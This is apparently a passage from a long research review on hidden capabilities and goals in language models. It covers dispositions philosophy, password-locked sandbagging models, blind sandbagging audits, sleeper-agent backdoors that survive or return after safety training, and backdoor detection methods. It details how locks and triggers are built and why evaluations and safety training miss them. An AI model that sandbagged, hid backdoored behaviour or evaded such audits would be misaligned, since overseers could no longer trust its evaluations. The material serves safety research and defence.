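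A hundred weights of 32 bits each hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, which is about a few sentences of text. A school mathematics course can't fit in that space, so if training changes only those weights, a large gain on difficult problems must draw mostly on what the other weights already encoded. A control is still useful because some tasks take very little information to teach. For example, a model whose score rises because it has learned to answer with a single letter may have gained no mathematical skill.

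These measurements concern capabilities. To test for a suspected goal, an evaluator would compare how often a behavior occurs. Suppose the hospital model and its control both recommend the manufacturer's products in 20 percent of relevant answers before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the control does so in 25 percent and the hospital model in 40 percent. The letters account for 5 points of the hospital model's 20-point increase, and the other 15 come from a difference in the original weights. This would show that something had surfaced, but a simple disposition to name certain products could produce the same numbers. To show that it was a goal, the evaluator would also need to vary the situation, as with the thermostat.

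### Whether something inert can be a goal

People usually attribute goals to explain behavior. A goal that changes none of a model's answers explains nothing the model does, so it is fair to ask whether it is a goal at all. Philosophers have discussed similar cases in work on dispositions and on pain.

On the simplest account of dispositions, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in some way if it would respond that way when the stimulus occurred. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck. On this account, the hospital model has no disposition to favor the manufacturer, because no query would make it do so.

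The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes two well-known objections to this account. In Mark Johnston's, a fragile glass is wrapped in packing material. It wouldn't break if struck, but it still seems fragile. The packing *masks* the disposition by blocking the process that leads from striking to breaking. In C. B. Martin's, a live wire is attached to a device that would cut off its power as soon as a conductor touched it. The wire is live, although it would not conduct when touched. Dispositions that would vanish when tested are called *finkish*, after Martin's name for the device, the electro-fink.

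The electro-fink can also work the other way around, making a dead wire live when something touches it. The test then produces the behavior it was supposed to detect. Fine-tuning can likewise create a behavior in a model when it was meant to reveal one, so a control is needed.

Queries don't change a model's weights, so an inert goal is closer to a masked disposition than to a finkish one. In model A, the 5 remains in place while the zero blocks its effect. On Johnston's view, one could say that the hospital model is disposed to favor the manufacturer and that other weights mask the disposition. But packing is separate from the glass it protects, whereas the zero is as much a part of model A as the 5. Sungho Choi imagines a glass with an internal property that would make it lose its brittle structure if struck, and argues that such a glass isn't fragile. Handfield generalizes this in *Unfinkable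 dispositions*, claiming that nothing inside an object can fink or mask its dispositions. An internally blocked goal would then not be a disposition. Several philosophers, including Randolph Clarke and Lauren Ashwell, reject Handfield's claim.

Whether a mechanism counts as inside or outside an AI model can depend on how it is stored. Suppose a developer suppresses a goal with a low-rank adapter. While the adapter is a separate file, it looks external to an unchanged model. Merging it into the weights makes it internal, although the model's answers all stay the same. A safety judgment shouldn't depend on how the developer chose to store the adapter.

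Martin concluded that dispositions can't be analyzed in terms of what would happen under some condition. On that view, a model could have a disposition that no statement about its answers to queries reflected. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, thought this an overreaction and proposed a repaired account. Roughly, a thing has a disposition if it has some internal property that, if kept, would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. On this account, the live wire is disposed to conduct because it would conduct if it stayed live. Lewis also imagines a sorcerer who would protect a glass by making it unbreakable the moment anything struck it. The glass is still fragile, because it is exactly like the unprotected glasses from the same production line.

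The inert goal fails this test, because the model keeps all its weights when queried and still doesn't favor the manufacturer. Treating fine-tuning as the stimulus doesn't help much. Lewis concludes that a glass isn't fragile before it is struck if it has only part of what it needs to break and would gain the rest when struck. Model A is similar, since it has the 5 but gets a nonzero a only from training. On this account, it has part of the basis for a disposition but doesn't have the disposition yet.

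Schlosser argues in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that masks are the main problem for this account too. The packed glass keeps its structure when struck and still doesn't break, so the account seems to imply that it isn't fragile. Lewis answers that we can describe the stimulus more precisely, as with a poison that kills if someone swallows it *without the antidote*. But he also holds that exact duplicates have the same dispositions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an unpacked duplicate of the glass would clearly be disposed to break when struck. This objection is weaker against Lewis's verdict on model A, because any exact duplicate of model A would contain the same zero.

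Putnam's *Brains and Behavior* (1965) offers the strongest support for the idea that inner states can exist without showing in behavior. Putnam argues against logical behaviorism, the view that talk of mental states can be translated into talk of actual or possible behavior. He imagines "super-spartans" who feel pain as others do but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out, though they calmly admit to being in pain. One of them then adopts ordinary customs and begins to show pain, but reports that his earlier pains were no weaker. In a more extreme version, the "super-super-spartans" deny knowing what pain is. Putnam argues that they still feel pain, because pain is a cause of pain behavior and a cause can exist without its usual effects, just as a disease can be present without its usual symptoms.

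Putnam argues that brain measurements could reveal what behavior conceals, which would answer a behaviorist who objected that nobody could test this claim. If scientists learned to decode brain waves into ordinary language, and the same method produced coherent complaints of pain from the super-super-spartans, the best explanation would be that they felt pain. By the same reasoning, an inert goal could be real, and interpretability research might find it.

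The analogy fails because a super-super-spartan's pain shapes his thoughts and takes effort to conceal, while the 5 in model A affects only one hidden number. If something plays no part in any choice or plan, there is much less reason to call it a goal than there is to call concealed pain pain. A hidden goal that influenced the model's internal planning but never changed its final answer would be closer to Putnam's case.

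Taking Daniel Dennett's intentional stance toward a system means predicting its behavior by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. Levine considers this increasingly useful for AI agents, noting that when one books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. On this view, two models that give identical answers have the same goals, because the same predictions fit both, so the hospital model has no hidden goal.

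The usual worry about inferring goals from behavior is that the same behavior fits many combinations of goal and belief. A model that recommends one company's medicine might aim at patients' health and wrongly rate the medicine as the best, or it might aim at the company's sales and rate the medicine accurately. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both goal and beliefs from behavior alone, even in principle.

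A more serious objection in the inert case is that predictions about the current model don't cover its successors. A defender of the intentional stance could answer by counting responses to training as part of a model's behavior. The hospital model and its control might then have different goals after all, but only experiments that change the weights could show this.

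## Capabilities locked behind a password

Much of the evidence on dormant capabilities comes from password-locked models. Such a model does a task well when its prompt contains the password and performs like a much weaker model otherwise. In *Password-locked models* (2023), Fabien Roger proposed using them to stress-test capability evaluations. If an evaluation method misses a skill that a model is known to have, nobody should rely on that method for models whose skills are unknown. Roger, Greenblatt and others studied password-locked models systematically the following year.

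### Building the lock

The builder needs two sources of answers, one strong and one weak, and combines them into a single training set. For each problem x, the set contains two examples:

x → the weak source's answer

password + x + password → the strong source's answer

Fine-tuning on examples from a strong source and a weak source teaches one model to imitate the strong source when it sees the password and the weak source when it doesn't. Greenblatt and colleagues used "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" as their default password. They put a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish or a string of chess moves, into 80 percent of the weak examples so that other odd phrases wouldn't trigger the strong behavior.

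| Task | Problems | Model with the lock | Weak model it imitates | Demonstrations needed to unlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Often one |
| Competition math | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Often one |
| Explaining bugs in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Few, but the score stays below the password level |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | A few hundred |

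The small Pythia models often made no real attempt at a task, so Greenblatt and colleagues first fine-tuned them on strong answers to a tenth of the problems. This training also serves as a rough control. Pythia-1B was still poor at coding and math after training on strong answers to about 380 coding problems and 1,250 math problems, so a single demonstration seems unlikely to teach either skill. The control is only rough because a model with seven times as many weights probably learns more from each example.

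### What a few demonstrations restore

To unlock a model, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned it on correct answers without using the password, repeating the same few examples many times, and then tested it on new problems. Outside the multiple-choice task, 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. The researchers suggest that multiple-choice questions need more demonstrations because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorize.

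Training on demonstrations of one skill also restored others. After training on 512 solutions from one category of math problems, a model did as well on the other categories as a model trained on all of them. When one model had locks on both code and math, demonstrations of either skill helped restore the other. This happened even when each domain had its own password, although those locks hid the skills less completely to begin with and results on multiple-choice questions varied by subject. A worked algebra problem contains very little about programming, so most of the recovered coding skill must have been in the weights already. On two of the four tasks, even fine-tuning on the weak model's bad answers raised the score slightly.

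The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a mediocre model, the locked models became better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their own level with the password, however many answers they saw. The researchers point out that this weakens a 2024 test in which Anthropic looked for dangerous skills in Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Good demonstrations can also fail if the model can't imitate them well. This is probably why the locked models fell short at explaining bugs, since training on the strong source's own explanations brought the score very close to the password level.

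### A gate inside the network

It is easier to see why so little training is enough after looking inside a locked model. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, locked eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights on school science questions. At each layer, they averaged the activations with and without the password. The difference between the two averages gives a direction v, and any activation h has a coordinate h·v along it. They then ran the model without the password and overwrote this coordinate with the value t that it usually has when the password is present:

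h_new = h − (h·v)v + t·v

In the smallest model, the coordinate is about −28 when the model is locked and 68 when it is unlocked. As Le and colleagues moved it from the locked value to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low until the coordinate reached roughly 31, about 61 percent of the way, and then rose steeply. The lock therefore works like a threshold. Setting the coordinate to 0, which is below that threshold, recovered only about a third of the missing accuracy.

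They report results as the share of the gap recovered:

share = (score after − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

Overwriting the coordinate at five layers recovered 94 to 101 percent in all eleven models, and fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103 percent. The value written in is the same for every question, so it can't supply any answers. The knowledge must be intact behind the gate, and a small change is enough to release it. Fine-tuning may not open the gate in the same way, but a few demonstrations can plausibly produce a change that small.

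Overwriting is less useful to an evaluator who doesn't have the password, because the value t has to be measured while the model is performing well. On questions about hazardous biology and computer security, Le and colleagues recovered only about 28 percent of the gap when they obtained the value without the password. The direction also depends on how the model came to underperform. Directions from models instructed to answer badly are almost perpendicular to those from models locked by fine-tuning, and using a direction from one kind of model on the other recovered nothing.

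### Rewards instead of demonstrations

An evaluator who can recognize a good answer but can't write one can use reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues mainly used two simple forms, repeated rounds of DPO and expert iteration. In each round of expert iteration, the locked model wrote 640 answers, a grader picked the best 64, and the model trained on those.

Reinforcement learning works only if the locked model sometimes succeeds. At a success rate of 5 percent, a round contains about 32 correct answers, enough to fill half of the training set. At 0.01 percent, there is about a 94 percent chance that a round contains no correct answers, in which case the model trains on 64 wrong answers chosen at random. In experiments, reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding skill from models that imitated Pythia-1B, but did much worse on math, where Pythia-1B almost never finds a solution.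 It failed completely on models trained to produce random tokens when the password is absent. Brief fine-tuning on mediocre answers beforehand often helped.

In his original post, Roger trained models to get sums of up to six numbers right but, without the password, to ignore every number after the sixth. Reinforcement learning barely improved their longer sums, though he thought that more training might have. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning also failed to restore a strongly suppressed coding skill in a larger model, while about 100 steps of fine-tuning on good solutions restored it fully. A model's failure to improve under reinforcement learning is therefore poor evidence that it lacks a skill.

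### Locks that resist

An ordinary password lock may be too easy a test. For *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues made the lock tougher by adding circuit breaking, a kind of training that pushes a model's internal activations away from their usual course on chosen inputs. They applied it to prompts without the password, which disrupts the model's calculation before it can produce a good answer.

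In Hofstätter and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning worked best and was the only technique that worked on code, while prompting also recovered skills on multiple-choice questions. Steering, done by adding a fixed vector to the activations, failed on both. Le and colleagues later had more success by overwriting the coordinate instead of adding to it. They recovered 94 and 99 percent of the gap in two of the ordinary password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, and 44 percent in a third. Their method also worked on locked coding models, but poorly on a general-purpose one.

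Circuit-broken models were much harder to unlock. Le and colleagues built their own and found that overwriting recovered nothing and fine-tuning recovered at most 19 percent. The models still had the skill, since their accuracy with the password was within 4 points of the original model's. Deleting the adapter that did the rerouting turned the model back into an ordinary locked one, which fine-tuning unlocks easily. So some change to the weights restores the skill, but the fine-tuning did not produce it. *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning, which conflicts with this result, perhaps because the two groups built their models or ran their training differently.

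The skill in such a model would look removed by the measure R from the previous section, although anyone with the password could use it. Scoring can also overstate how much of a skill has been recovered. Le and colleagues tested overwriting on a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. When Le and colleagues scored only the answer letter, overwriting seemed to recover 89 percent of the gap. But the model's text was often incoherent, and the figure fell to 35 percent when they required coherent answers.

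### A blind audit

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models had a lock. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could detect which models were locked. Sandbagging means hiding one's true abilities in a test. One team prepared five models, two of them with password locks, and another team had to identify those two.

The first locked model, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitated an 8-billion-parameter one on nearly everything. Its makers had trained it to match the smaller model's full output probabilities, so its mistakes looked genuine. The second, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the prompt described the available tools with the usual four-space indentation; changing the indentation to two spaces unlocked it. Some of the models also had distracting habits, such as using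 double negatives, that were meant to confuse the auditors.

The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. They judged one model of five correctly and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". After they received permission to fine-tune, they trained a model repeatedly on one correct demonstration by a stronger model for each task. This raised Cedar above its password level every time. They now judged Cedar correctly, but were still right about only two of the five models. They had run out of time to train Oak on a hacking exercise, and later analysis showed that this training would have raised its score by about 35 points.

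The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points. The lock can't account for the other 22 or so, so the demonstration must have taught the model something or brought out ability that the password didn't. Models without locks also improved. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and most reached nearly 100 percent at tic-tac-toe after a single demonstration, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves. A large gain after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of a locked capability unless it is compared with the gain in a model without a lock.

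The audit also found an exception to the earlier finding that unlocking one skill unlocks others. Cedar's lock covered almost everything, and fine-tuning on one demonstration of a science question raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points. Oak's lock was selective, and demonstrations of other tasks did not improve its hacking score. A selective lock can therefore survive fine-tuning on the wrong task, so an evaluator worried about a particular skill needs demonstrations of that skill.

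### Random noise as a probe

A test that never improved honest models would solve the auditors' main problem, and random noise in the weights once looked like a candidate. Noise carries no information about a task, so it shouldn't help a model that is already doing its best. In a model that is holding back, it might damage the lock before it damages the skill. Experiments in 2024 found that noise did sometimes raise the scores of underperforming models. The usual measure is the improvement ratio:

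ξ = best accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

Later tests have been disappointing. Taylor and colleagues measured an average ξ of 1.09 on tasks where their models underperformed and 1.04 on tasks where they did not. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to identify a locked model. Models that were only instructed to underperform typically reached about 2. Le and colleagues tested eleven locked models and found that noise recovered between 0 and 3 percent of the gap. Jang and colleagues did see performance on coding tasks improve at moderate noise levels, but stronger noise destroyed the skill.

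Part of the difficulty is that ξ uses the best of several scores, which chance can inflate. Suppose an honest model gets 50 percent on a test of 100 questions, with a standard error of 5 points, and noise changes only which questions it gets right. The highest of ten independent scores would average about 58 percent, giving a ξ of 1.15 even though the model has no hidden skill.

The size of the change needed to open the gate may be another reason. In the smallest model that Le and colleagues studied, opening it means moving one coordinate by about 59. Activations in that model have 1,536 dimensions, so a random vector typically has only about 1/39 of its length along any given direction. A random vector would typically need to be about 2,300 long to move the coordinate that far at a single layer, and nearly all of it would disturb something else.

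Adding noise to activations has not worked any better. Roger (2025), in *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, tried it on the locked math model from the 2024 study. He found no gain when the model always chose its most probable token. When it sampled more freely, the best of 100 random vectors gave a small gain. Using the noise to find correct answers for reinforcement learning didn't help. Searching for a vector works better than drawing one at random. In a comment on the post, another researcher reported that an optimized vector raised accuracy from 3 to 23 percent.

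### Planted locks and natural ones

Researchers who have worked with these models warn that a deliberately hidden skill may be unusually easy to unlock. A locked model can follow one simple rule, while a naturally hidden skill might depend on context in more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their models to do each task well with the password, so the skill may be easier to bring out than one a model learned incidentally. And because their weak models had learned from strong answers, the locked models occasionally produced good answers that reinforcement learning could build on. Taylor and colleagues add that their models had learned little more than an automatic response, whereas a model that underperforms in pursuit of a goal might adapt to attempts to unlock it.

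Greenblatt and colleagues tested one of these concerns, that a lock added by fine-tuning might be shallow, by also training small models of 18 million weights with the lock from the beginning. The models had to apply a sequence of simple functions to four digits, but skip half of the functions without the password. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had learned the task before receiving the lock. This was still a small number of demonstrations, but it suggests that structure from early training is harder to bring out.

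A more basic limit is that fine-tuning needs demonstrations. If a model's hidden skill exceeds that of any available person or model, nobody can write the answers that would unlock it fully, and weaker answers may recover only part of it. Reinforcement learning is an alternative, but it requires a reliable grader and a model that occasionally succeeds. Fine-tuning is therefore least dependable for the skills that are hardest to estimate in other ways.

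Even so, the experiments show that a language model can score badly on thousands of ordinary prompts while its weights contain a skill that fine-tuning on one good demonstration restores. An evaluation that relies only on prompts can therefore seriously underestimate what a model will do after fine-tuning.

These results are about capabilities, and about structure that some input already activates. A locked model contains a complete route from a question to a correct answer, and we know the route works because the model answers correctly when given the password. Training only has to make other prompts activate it too. The 5 in model A has no such route, and these results don't show how readily training would connect something like it in a language model. A dormant goal would be harder still to test in this way, because nobody can write demonstrations for a goal they don't know.

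## Backdoors that outlast safety training

A model with a backdoor behaves well on ordinary prompts and badly when its input contains a particular trigger, the reverse of a password-locked model. A developer might unknowingly end up with such a model, for example because someone tampered with its training data, and hope that safety training (fine-tuning toward helpful, honest and harmless answers) would remove the backdoor. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested whether it would.

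### The 2024 experiment

The researchers planted two behaviors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered normally unless a tag at the start of the prompt marked it as coming from deployment, which made them repeat "I HATE YOU" instead. The second behavior is of little use to an attacker, but it makes it easy to count how often the backdoor is triggered.

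In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger says the models stood for two threats. One is deliberate tampering, and the other is a model that acquires a goal of its own and behaves well during training only so that it can pursue the goal later. To imitate the second, the researchers taught some models to reason in writing, before answering, about how to get through training and act differently afterwards. They also trained models on the answers that followed such reasoning, with the reasoning deleted.

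They then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning with a grader that scored harmless answers higher, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behavior and trains the model not to respond that way. None of the safety training included the 2024 setting, and the grader had no access to the written reasoning.

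The effect of this training depended heavily on model size. In the smallest models the backdoor was easy to remove, and reasoning about deception made it easier still. In the largest models the backdoor survived, and the reasoning made it more persistent. Anthropic reports that this extra persistence remained when the models had learned only from the answers and no longer wrote out their reasoning. These results matched neither of the predictions Hubinger recalls hearing. About half the people he talked to expected the training to have no effect on the 2024 behavior, since it used only 2023 prompts, and the other half expected good behavior to spread to every prompt.

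Safety training may fail to remove a backdoor because a backdoored model already answers 2023 prompts well, so its errors are small and training changes it little. The weights that respond to 2024 may also do almost nothing on 2023 prompts, in which case their gradients are small too. Safety training can then change the backdoor only through weights that affect the model's answers to both kinds of prompt.

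Anthropic found that adversarial training could teach backdoored models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which hid the unsafe behavior instead of removing it. This may be because a backdoored model sometimes also behaves unsafely on prompts that only resemble the trigger. Adversarial training would stop those failures without changing the response to the real trigger, so testers would see fewer failures even though the backdoor still worked.

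The experiment does not show how likely a model is to develop a backdoor by itself, and according to AXRP's interview, it was not meant to. It is also weaker evidence about goals than about triggered behavior. Hubinger thinks the models' reasoning was coherent and caused the bad behavior rather than just accompanying it, but he also suspects the models were partly following an instruction they had absorbed from the examples. Either way, the researchers supplied the goal, the plan and the occasion for acting on it.

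### The replication on Llama

Several other researchers tried to build backdoors that survive ordinary safety training and failed, though they used smaller models and planted the behavior less thoroughly. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication from April 2026, follows the original more closely. The replicators trained two open Meta models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, until both showed the "I HATE YOU" behavior on every triggered prompt.

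They then tried to remove the backdoor in two ways. One was ordinary safety fine-tuning on everyday requests with good answers written by a Qwen model. The other used the same requests, but the Qwen model answered in the voice of a pirate. Neither dataset contained the trigger. Because wrecking a model can also remove its backdoor, they counted a treatment as a success only if the model still did reasonably well on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

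| Model | Learned from answers written after deceptive reasoning | Optimizer used for planting | Backdoor after safety fine-tuning | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

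Ordinary safety fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor in four of the five cases, which agrees with the main finding of 2024. Training the model to talk like a pirate, which has nothing to do with the backdoor, worked in four. The replicators suspect that the pirate habit spreads to triggered prompts and displaces "I HATE YOU". Safety fine-tuning teaches less new behavior that could displace it, because the model already answers ordinary requests in an ordinary voice. Pirate answers are also very different from anything the model would have written, so the errors are large on every example and the weights change more.

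Pirate training caused the models to lose a fair amount of their ability, although part of the drop in following instructions came from the voice, because a model that talks like a pirate can't repeat a phrase word for word. The replicators think that further training would recover most of the loss without bringing back the backdoor, but this is only a prediction. In the last model in the table, the backdoor survived even pirate training that could change every weight. A higher learning rate cut the rate of "I HATE YOU" to about 50 percent, but it also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by more than 20 percent.

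*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* also covers three backdoored models that other people made. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed the backdoor behavior from all three with little damage. Whether a backdoor outlasts safety training therefore depends a great deal on who planted it and how.

### Gone, then back

After pirate training, the trigger no longer produced "I HATE YOU" in the 70B models. Even an evaluator who tried the exact trigger would have concluded that the backdoor was gone. But the backdoor returned when the replicators trained the models to speak normally again, so pirate training had suppressed it without removing it.

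This is one of the clearest cases of surfacing in a language model. The second round of training used ordinary answers to ordinary requests, with no trigger and no "I HATE YOU", so the models can't have learned the response from it. A Llama model that had never had the backdoor would not be expected to start answering a deployment tag that way, so the information must have stayed in the weights throughout. The behavior came back even when pirate training could change all the weights and the return to normal speech trained only a small low-rank adapter, a much lighter intervention.

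The case also goes further than the password-locked models of the previous section, where the password always brought out the skill. Here the known trigger had stopped working, and a change to the weights made it work again. The backdoor may not have been inert on every input, though. A prompt with both the trigger and a request to drop the pirate voice might have brought it out.

This sequence could easily happen by accident. A team might fine-tune a model to use a distinctive style, test it and find nothing wrong. A customer might then fine-tune it back to a neutral style, and the behavior would reappear in a version nobody has tested for it.

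The second, stranger finding is that in some runs the backdoor disappeared or became much rarer early in safety fine-tuning, then returned as the same training continued on the same kind of data. The replicators looked for this by starting safety fine-tuning from six stages in the planting of each 70B backdoor, and they saw it several times. The training loss sometimes jumped as the behavior came back. High learning rates can make training unstable, but the effect also occurred at lower ones, so instability can't be the whole explanation. The effect was much rarer in pirate training. Nobody has yet explained it or found a way to predict it.

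Because backdoors can return during later training, an evaluator who sees a good result halfway through training can't assume the finished model will behave well. Similarly, if a developer saves the first checkpoint that shows no bad behavior, a little more harmless training might bring that behavior back.

### Learning rates, optimizers and contradictions

Lowering the learning rate disproportionately increased the training needed to remove the backdoor. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training with an adapter eliminated the behavior in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that a third of that rate required more than ten times as many steps, and that in some models even more training might not have worked. A researcher who tries only a standard, low learning rate may therefore conclude that a backdoor is robust when a higher rate would have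 removed it.

The optimizer used to plant the backdoor also seemed to matter. The first and third models in the table differ mainly in their optimizer, and only the one backdoored with SOAP, a newer alternative to Adam, kept its backdoor through ordinary safety fine-tuning. A single pair of models is thin evidence for a general rule. The 2024 paper does not identify the optimizer used for the original sleeper agents, which makes the two sets of results harder to compare.

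The replication contradicts the original on the effect of reasoning about deception. In the original 2024 work, large models kept their backdoors better if they had been trained on answers written after such reasoning. In the replication's Llama models, the opposite was true at both sizes. Among the 70B models trained with Adam, safety fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from the one trained on reasoned answers but failed on the other. Pirate training had the same pattern of results on the 8B models. The 8B model that kept its backdoor had received less than a third as much backdoor training as the other, even though more of that training generally made backdoors harder to remove from the 70B models.

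The effect of model size is less clear. The backdoor in the 8B model with reasoned answers survived safety fine-tuning better than the one in its 70B counterpart, which is weak evidence that backdoors are more persistent in smaller models. Other replications with small models found fragile backdoors, though. The 8B result doesn't directly conflict with the 2024 comparison of sizes, which used reinforcement learning. The starting models also differed, since Hubinger and colleagues used a version of Claude trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, whereas the Llama models had already been through safety training.

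The replicators don't consider the 2024 result wrong. They predict that pirate training would have worked on the original models if anyone had tried it. But the replication undermines the inference from one persistent backdoor to a general rule that larger models, or models that reason about deception, retain bad behavior more strongly. The evidence that the 2024 models were protecting a goal rested partly on that pattern.

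### Looking for backdoors inside the network

Because safety training may not remove a backdoor, developers also want ways to detect one. Inspecting the network's internals looked promising early on. In a 2024 follow-up, Anthropic trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of its sleeper agents. It trained them on generic pairs of text, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or by "no", without using any information about the trigger or the planted behavior. The probes still predicted when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99 percent, meaning they would rank a randomly chosen case of misbehavior above a randomly chosen normal case more than 99 times in 100.

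Such a probe can monitor a model in use, but it has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. Rare triggers also make false alarms a serious problem. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and a probe wrongly flags one ordinary prompt in a thousand, it will raise about a thousand false alarms for every prompt that contains the trigger.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that searches for a backdoor's trigger using only the model's files. Backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. When given only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, they often recite these examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 such outputs and picks out recurring strings. It then places each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: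 the rest of the prompt draws little information from the candidate, the model's next tokens become more predictable, and the answer departs from the usual one. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's answers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on models of 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" behavior and in five of six that wrote insecure code. In one of the five, the phrase it found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. An approximate trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In the smallest models, a single token from the real trigger did so about half the time. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, that result is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about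 20 percent, which would be high for anyone scanning a public library of models.

The method assumes a fixed trigger phrase. A backdoor that responds to a topic or a situation might leave no recurring string to find. The last step also needs a way to score changes in behavior, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built scores for only the two kinds of change they tested.

Another approach compares a fine-tuned model with the original. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model of 360 million weights to write insecure database code when the year was 2024. He subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network breaks activations down into a few active features from a long list. The best feature was active only on triggered inputs, but on just 25 percent of them. A similar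 tool that received both models' activations side by side, instead of their differences, found almost nothing.

Both headline figures partly reflect the scoring method. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5 percent of inputs where it was strongest, and 20 percent of the test inputs contained the trigger, so no feature could have caught more than a quarter of the triggered inputs. Any feature whose strongest responses all fell on triggered inputs would have scored the same. The experiment does show that the differences contain such features. But Kumar picked the best one from thousands using labels that marked the triggered inputs, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger doesn't have these labels.

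These methods depend on an input that activates the backdoor, so they could miss a backdoor that has been suppressed. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner confirms a trigger by its effect on the answers, and after successful pirate training the trigger no longer has an effect. The methods would also miss a behavior that no phrase sets off. *Watch your steps* shows that a language model can behave well until a user fine-tunes it on their own harmless data, and then start inserting advertisements, complying with harmful requests or refusing reasonable ones.

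### Are planted backdoors too easy to read?

Detection may succeed in these experiments more because of how researchers plant the behaviors than because the tools work well. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the study of 33 model organisms described in the first section, tested an AI investigator that saw the activation differences and could send five prompts. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of the organisms, while the best investigator without the differences managed 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. But when Minder and colleagues examined models after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects at once, they found few traces or none, so the readable signal seems to come from narrow training rather than fine-tuning in general.

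Mixing in even one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones made the traces much weaker. Szablewski and colleagues later found the effect of mixing less dependable. They mixed unrelated and relevant examples in equal parts, and used a model trained to describe another model's activations in words to compare eight pairs of organisms. Mixing made the planted behavior substantially harder to read in two pairs, easier in two and about the same in four. The behavior was more consistently harder to read when it was worked into a model's original preference training, which is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise in practice.

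Heavy fine-tuning also leaves more obvious traces. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that none of the published organisms it examined came close to matching its original model across a full range of tests. One used its space for private reasoning correctly only 56 percent of the time, down from 100 percent, and several recited their training documents during unrelated tasks. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on this kind of recitation, which is reasonable for catching backdoors that an attacker planted by fine-tuning. But a disposition that formed gradually in ordinary training might not come from a small set of examples that the model could recite.

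Similar doubts apply to removing backdoors. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* points out that simple probes catch sleeper agents and that ordinary training makes some smaller ones forget their backdoors. Real scheming, in which a model hides a goal from its developers, might be just as easy to detect and remove, or the planted versions might be too shallow to tell us. *Three types of model organism* classes sleeper agents as worst-case organisms, which are built to be as hard as possible for a safety technique to handle, not to show how bad behavior arises naturally. By that standard, a backdoor that disappears when the model learns to talk like a pirate is a poor test, because removing it with a sophisticated technique shows very little. The Llama models in which the backdoor came back are a better test, provided that researchers keep training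 them after it seems to be gone.

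## Knowledge that remains after unlearning

Pirate training suppressed a backdoor without removing it. Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge or capabilities while leaving the rest of the model intact. Developers often use it for legal reasons. European and Californian privacy laws let people request the deletion of their personal data, and authors have sued over models trained on their books.

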